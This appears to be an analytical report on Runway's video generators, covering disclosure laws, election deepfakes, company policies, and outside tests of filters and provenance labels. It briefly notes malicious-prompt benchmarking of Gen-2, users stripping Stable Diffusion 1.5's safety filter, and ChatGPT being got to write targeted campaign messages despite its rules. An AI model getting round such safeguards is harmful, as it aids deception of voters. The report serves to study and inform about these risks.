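C2PA metadata is a good start on the first duty, because C2PA is an established standard and the manifest has room for all of this information. But metadata alone may not count as "durable", since an ordinary upload can remove it. The mark on free exports may not satisfy the second duty, because a company's name does not tell viewers that a clip is AI-generated. For the third duty, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) calls for a tool that lets people assess whether the company's system created or altered a piece of content. A page that only reads manifests could not do this for most clips that people find on social media.

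The state can seek $5,000 per violation and count each day as a new violation, so one that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million. Runway could afford that, but a court can also order a company to comply. The man in the fake video could not sue under this law, because only state authorities can enforce it.

Runway must also require companies that license its models to keep the hidden disclosure working. If it learns that a licensee has modified a model to disable the disclosure, it has 96 hours to revoke the license. From January 2027, sites that host other companies' AI systems may not knowingly offer ones that lack the disclosure. This rule seems to be aimed at sites that let people download models, so it may not cover Runway, which only runs them. From the same date, large online platforms must detect provenance data and show it to users, which should make Runway's metadata more useful.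 When Morgan Lewis published its summary in August, state legislators were considering a bill, SB 1000, that would remove the one-million threshold and drop the visible label.

The European Union's rule is broader. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable. According to a study by the European Commission (2026), the marking must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* gives December 2, 2026 as the deadline for all providers that offer their products in the Union, so the duty now applies to Runway's service there, regardless of how many users it has. Google watermarks its videos frame by frame, so it is hard to argue that metadata is the most robust marking technically feasible.

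Article 50 also requires anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work, including Runway's customers, to disclose that it is artificial. The rules are lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work, and people acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt. The requirement turns part of what Valenzuela described as a social norm into a legal obligation.

In Europe, companies commit separately to building a detector. Indicator reports that 82 have done so by signing the relevant section of a voluntary code of practice, but it is unclear whether Runway is among them. In August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors at 13 companies, not including Runway, that were large enough for California's law to cover, by outside traffic estimates. Seven did not appear to have one. Of the six detectors they found, only one correctly identified every test image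 from its own company's generator.

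## Election fears and what outsiders have found

In October 2024, a month before the US presidential election, anyone could make a video with Runway or its rival Pika. In *Deepfake videos are a possible election threat*, Nover wrote that OpenAI and Meta had given their models, Sora and Movie Gen, only to small groups of professionals, largely because they worried about disinformation in a year full of elections. Nover thought quality still limited the danger, because blurry patches, lag and objects that vanished between frames often showed that a video was made with AI. But Nover also wrote that if no fake video caused chaos in the US, one would almost certainly disrupt an election elsewhere soon.

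### The 2024 election

In *'Not the AI election'*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2024) found that the expected wave of AI fakes did not reach American voters. The best-known fake of the campaign was a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice, which a street magician made in 20 minutes for a dollar. Foreign influence operations more often hired actors than used AI. In one staged video, a woman falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated.

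The experts Tuquero interviewed gave different reasons. Paul Barrett of New York University said that people hadn't needed AI to mislead voters. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University partly credited bans, detection and public warnings. Both explanations are plausible, and they have different implications for Runway. If Barrett is right, safeguards had little to do with the calm of 2024, which could end as soon as AI becomes an easier way to mislead voters.

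Runway's models were public throughout the campaign, so the result somewhat supports Valenzuela's decision to release them early. We can learn almost nothing from it about Runway's filter, because 2024 would look the same whether the filter stopped many fakes or few people tried to make any. Meta and OpenAI reported that their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates, but Runway has published no such count.

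Politicians also used the existence of deepfakes to deny real evidence. Donald Trump said that a real crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, a candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI for offensive posts that CNN had traced to him. No filter can prevent this, because the politician doesn't need to generate anything.

### The 2026 midterms

In a March 2026 Marist University survey, 85 percent of Americans said AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Campaigns then started using AI heavily and were mostly open about it.

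The best running count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. Its reports *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) give the figures for May and September, respectively. For October, Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) gives the group's totals, and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) gives the share without a disclaimer.

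| 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 52% |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| October | 220 | at least $137 million | more than 70% |

After the vote, Deck (2026) reported a total from the journalism institute Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which would put 2024 spending at about $62,000 or less. That low figure probably reflects how few people were counting as well as how few campaigns were using AI. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads in the 2026 midterms.

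The figures are a fair test of Valenzuela's idea that disclosure should be a social norm. Campaigns have reputations to protect and opponents eager to embarrass them, so such a norm should affect them strongly. Most still didn't disclose, and the share that did fell as AI ads became more common. By September, average spending was about $550,000 per ad without a disclaimer and about $350,000 per ad with one. The true share without a disclaimer may be higher, because the Wesleyan Media Project found some of its ads by searching for disclaimers. No federal rule requires disclaimers, although at least 29 states have laws that ban or restrict AI in campaign ads.

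Many of the ads were closer to cartoons than to forgeries. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a favorite target. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes an ad from his opponent, Ken Paxton, in which an AI-generated Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis to include six genders. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes six more ads, from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity. The six ads gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook alone. In one, Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*.

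Few viewers would take that for real footage, but an obviously invented scene can still misinform. In another of the six ads, Talarico rolls out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" at the border for a group of armed men. He had really said that the border should have a giant welcome mat and a lock on the door. The ad left out the lock, so viewers could come away with a false idea of his policy. By contrast, a March ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee showed a synthetic Talarico reading aloud posts he really had written. Valenzuela's distinction between fiction and deception is hard to apply to either ad, because each mixes the two.

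It is unclear whether anyone made these ads with Runway. The Wesleyan Media Project does not list the tools behind the ads it counted, and Tuquero names a tool only once, for a picture rather than a video. When Texas governor Greg Abbott posted an image of what looked like a female Talarico, Google's Gemini app detected that Google's AI had made or edited most or all of it. Google's watermark was presumably still readable after the picture was posted on social media. A Runway clip would probably have lost its metadata when posted there, so Runway's absence from these accounts is weak evidence that campaigns didn't use it.

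It is also unclear how much the ads achieved. After the election, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans had suffered heavy losses and that Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, had won. An election result can't isolate the effect of AI ads, and Talarico might have won by more without them. But the side that spent most on them didn't get a decisive advantage. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

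Some of the harm may not appear in vote counts, and may depend less on whether any particular clip fooled anyone. Ernesto Calvo, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI videos would in the long term "desensitize voters to the importance of factually accurate information".

### Three clips under three sets of rules

Runway's usage policy bans impersonation, deliberate deception and the use of anyone's image without permission, but it has no separate election rule. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* go much further, prohibiting election interference, attempts to discourage people from voting, and "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, whoever produces it. Luma AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the Dream Machine video generator, ban deepfakes and "political manipulation". They also require users to say publicly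 that a clip is AI-generated if it resembles a real person.

The table shows how these rules apply to a comedian's parody of a candidate, a fake video of a candidate conceding while people are still voting, and an ad in which a candidate uses AI to animate her own face.

| Clip | Runway | OpenAI | Luma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parody made without permission | Forbidden | Possibly allowed, if it is not campaign messaging | Probably allowed, if labeled as AI |
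| Fake concession speech | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Candidate's own AI advertisement | Allowed | Almost certainly forbidden | Allowed, if labeled as AI |

All three companies forbid fake videos of a candidate conceding, the clips that people worried about elections fear most. Runway's general rules prohibit such a clip on three grounds, because it impersonates the candidate, uses the candidate's image without permission and deliberately misleads voters. Runway doesn't need a separate election rule to ban the clip, but having one might affect enforcement. A company that specifically bans election fakes has a reason to train a filter for them and to review reports about them quickly on polling day. Runway promises priority only for reports about child safety.

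The companies differ much more over clips that deceive nobody. Runway lets a candidate advertise with AI but does not let a comedian use it to mock her without her consent. OpenAI's policy is nearly the opposite. The company says its restrictions are meant to give society more time to adapt to AI, which is a reason for caution about all campaigning, honest or not. Runway's consent rule is easier to defend for private individuals than for politicians. Satire was the most common purpose in a database of political deepfakes that Schiff and two colleagues built, so the rule forbids a large share of what people make.

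Taken literally, the rule would also forbid most of the attacks on Talarico, since he surely didn't agree to them. It is less clear whether Runway's filter would have stopped them, particularly if a developer had relaxed the public-figure check.

Explicit election rules do not always prevent misuse either. Tuquero noted in 2024 that The Washington Post had gotten ChatGPT to write campaign messages aimed at specific groups of voters, although OpenAI's rules forbade it. In 2026 the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested popular chatbots between February and August and again in October. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made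 it themselves.

Runway was also not among the 20 companies that announced the best-known joint pledge on the subject, an accord to combat deceptive AI in the 2024 elections. The companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and TikTok, announced it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, and others joined later. The accord was voluntary and its commitments were loose, so signing it would have shown that a company took the problem seriously but not that its filters worked.

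### Tests of the filters

In *T2VSafetyBench* (2024), Miao and colleagues gave thousands of malicious prompts to Runway's Gen-2, Pika, Stable Video Diffusion and Open-Sora. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the resulting videos were harmful and checked its judgments against those of human reviewers. No model was safest in every category. Gen-2 was comparatively safe on gore and disturbing content, while Pika was safer on politically sensitive prompts.

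The result is now mainly of historical interest, because Gen-2 dates from 2023 and Runway has replaced both the model and parts of the system around it. A weak model can also look safe in such tests because it fails to draw what the prompt describes, and it will lose that protection as it improves. But the uneven scores are another reason to want Runway's own 2024 figures broken down by category.

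An outsider would have difficulty repeating the test on today's Runway. To check whether the filter still catches 88 percent of violations, to within five percentage points at 95 percent confidence, a researcher would need to submit about 160 violating requests (1.96² × 0.88 × 0.12 / 0.05²), and that many again for each type of violation. Runway would probably suspend the account long before then, and it charges developers for blocked requests. Luma AI's terms are stricter and forbid customers to publish benchmarks or run security tests on the service. Companies have good reasons to stop strangers from probing their filters, but they could exempt vetted researchers.

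Researchers at the University of Chicago compared the public policies of 14 generative AI tools and read more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation. They found that most companies clearly state what they forbid but scatter the guidance across terms, FAQs and support pages, and that few explain how to report a problem or appeal a decision. It is unclear from the university's summary, which names ChatGPT, Midjourney and Gemini, whether Runway was among the 14.

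Runway does better, since it explains how to do both. Luma AI's *Content Moderation Policy* (2026) also explains how to appeal. But it lists no rule on elections or impersonation, so users have to read the much longer terms of service to find Luma's bans in those areas. Runway's guidance is also somewhat scattered, with its rules and their exceptions spread over a usage policy, two sets of terms, help pages and developer documentation.

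In the Reddit posts, people generally said that the tools blocked obviously malicious content well, but fiction writers and artists complained that the tools also blocked harmless work. Identical requests sometimes got different results. These complaints are consistent with the estimates of wrongly blocked requests at Runway, but they don't show how common such errors are, because people are more likely to post about a filter when it has annoyed them.

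### Tests of the labels

Runway's provenance data can help a voter only if a social platform keeps the data and shows it. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a fake Sora video that carried Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. Runway's clips carry the same kind of record, so there is little reason to think one would have fared better.

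The test used a single clip on each platform, and California's display rule for large platforms had not taken effect. Still, the test covers the part of the system that Runway controls least.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway has not always kept control of its models. In October 2022, before it had released a video model, it published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator based on work by researchers at Runway and LMU Munich, with computing power from Stability AI. Anyone could download the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and run it on their own computer. Users could remove its safety filter, and Runway could not see what they made or suspend them.

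In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web image links. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had drawn its training data from this collection. Thiel called the model the most popular one for producing explicit imagery. He recommended that sites stop distributing models based on it, where feasible, unless they had additional safeguards.

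Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in late August 2024, about eight months later. The Associated Press reported the removal as LAION was publishing a cleaned version of the dataset. Runway told the AP that it had planned to retire research models and code it no longer actively maintained. That may well be true, since the model was almost two years old and Runway had moved on to video. But Runway didn't mention the Stanford findings in its explanation, and a company acting on them would have had reason to remove the model sooner.

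Removing the model also achieved little, because other people had already copied and modified it, and copies stayed online. Valenzuela's comparison with a camera fits this release better than it fits Gen-4.5, because Runway handed over the tool and lost control of it. But the episode weakens the comparison too, because the most consequential decision, to publish the model, was one only the developer could make.

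### Reactions to live video

At Nvidia's GTC conference in San Jose in March 2026, Runway demonstrated a model that began streaming high-definition video less than 100 milliseconds after receiving a prompt. Most generators take seconds or minutes. PetaPixel's *This AI Model Creates Video in Real Time* warned that scammers could control an avatar that reacts to the victim during a conversation. New Atlas' *Instant, real-time video AI is now upon us, for better and worse* also raised concerns about persuasion, suggesting that video could read a viewer's body language and adapt to it.

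Both articles also gave reasons for calm. PetaPixel noted that the longer such a model runs, the more a character tends to drift from its original appearance, which could spoil a long call. New Atlas said the demonstration ran on a Vera Rubin system with 72 of Nvidia's newest processors, far more than an ordinary scammer could afford, though it expected that to change.

The hardware was never much of a barrier for anyone who could rent it. By July, Runway was offering Characters, its live avatars, through the cloud. They can do less than the model in the demonstration, but a talking face is enough for a fraudulent video call.

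Live video also weakens the safeguards that Runway built for clips. A filter can check a finished clip before the user receives it, but in a live conversation it has to check the video as it plays, so the victim may see part of a fake before the filter detects it. Delaying each reply to check it first would make the conversation less convincing. And when a caller sends the video through an ordinary video call, the victim receives no file from Runway and so has no Content Credentials to check.
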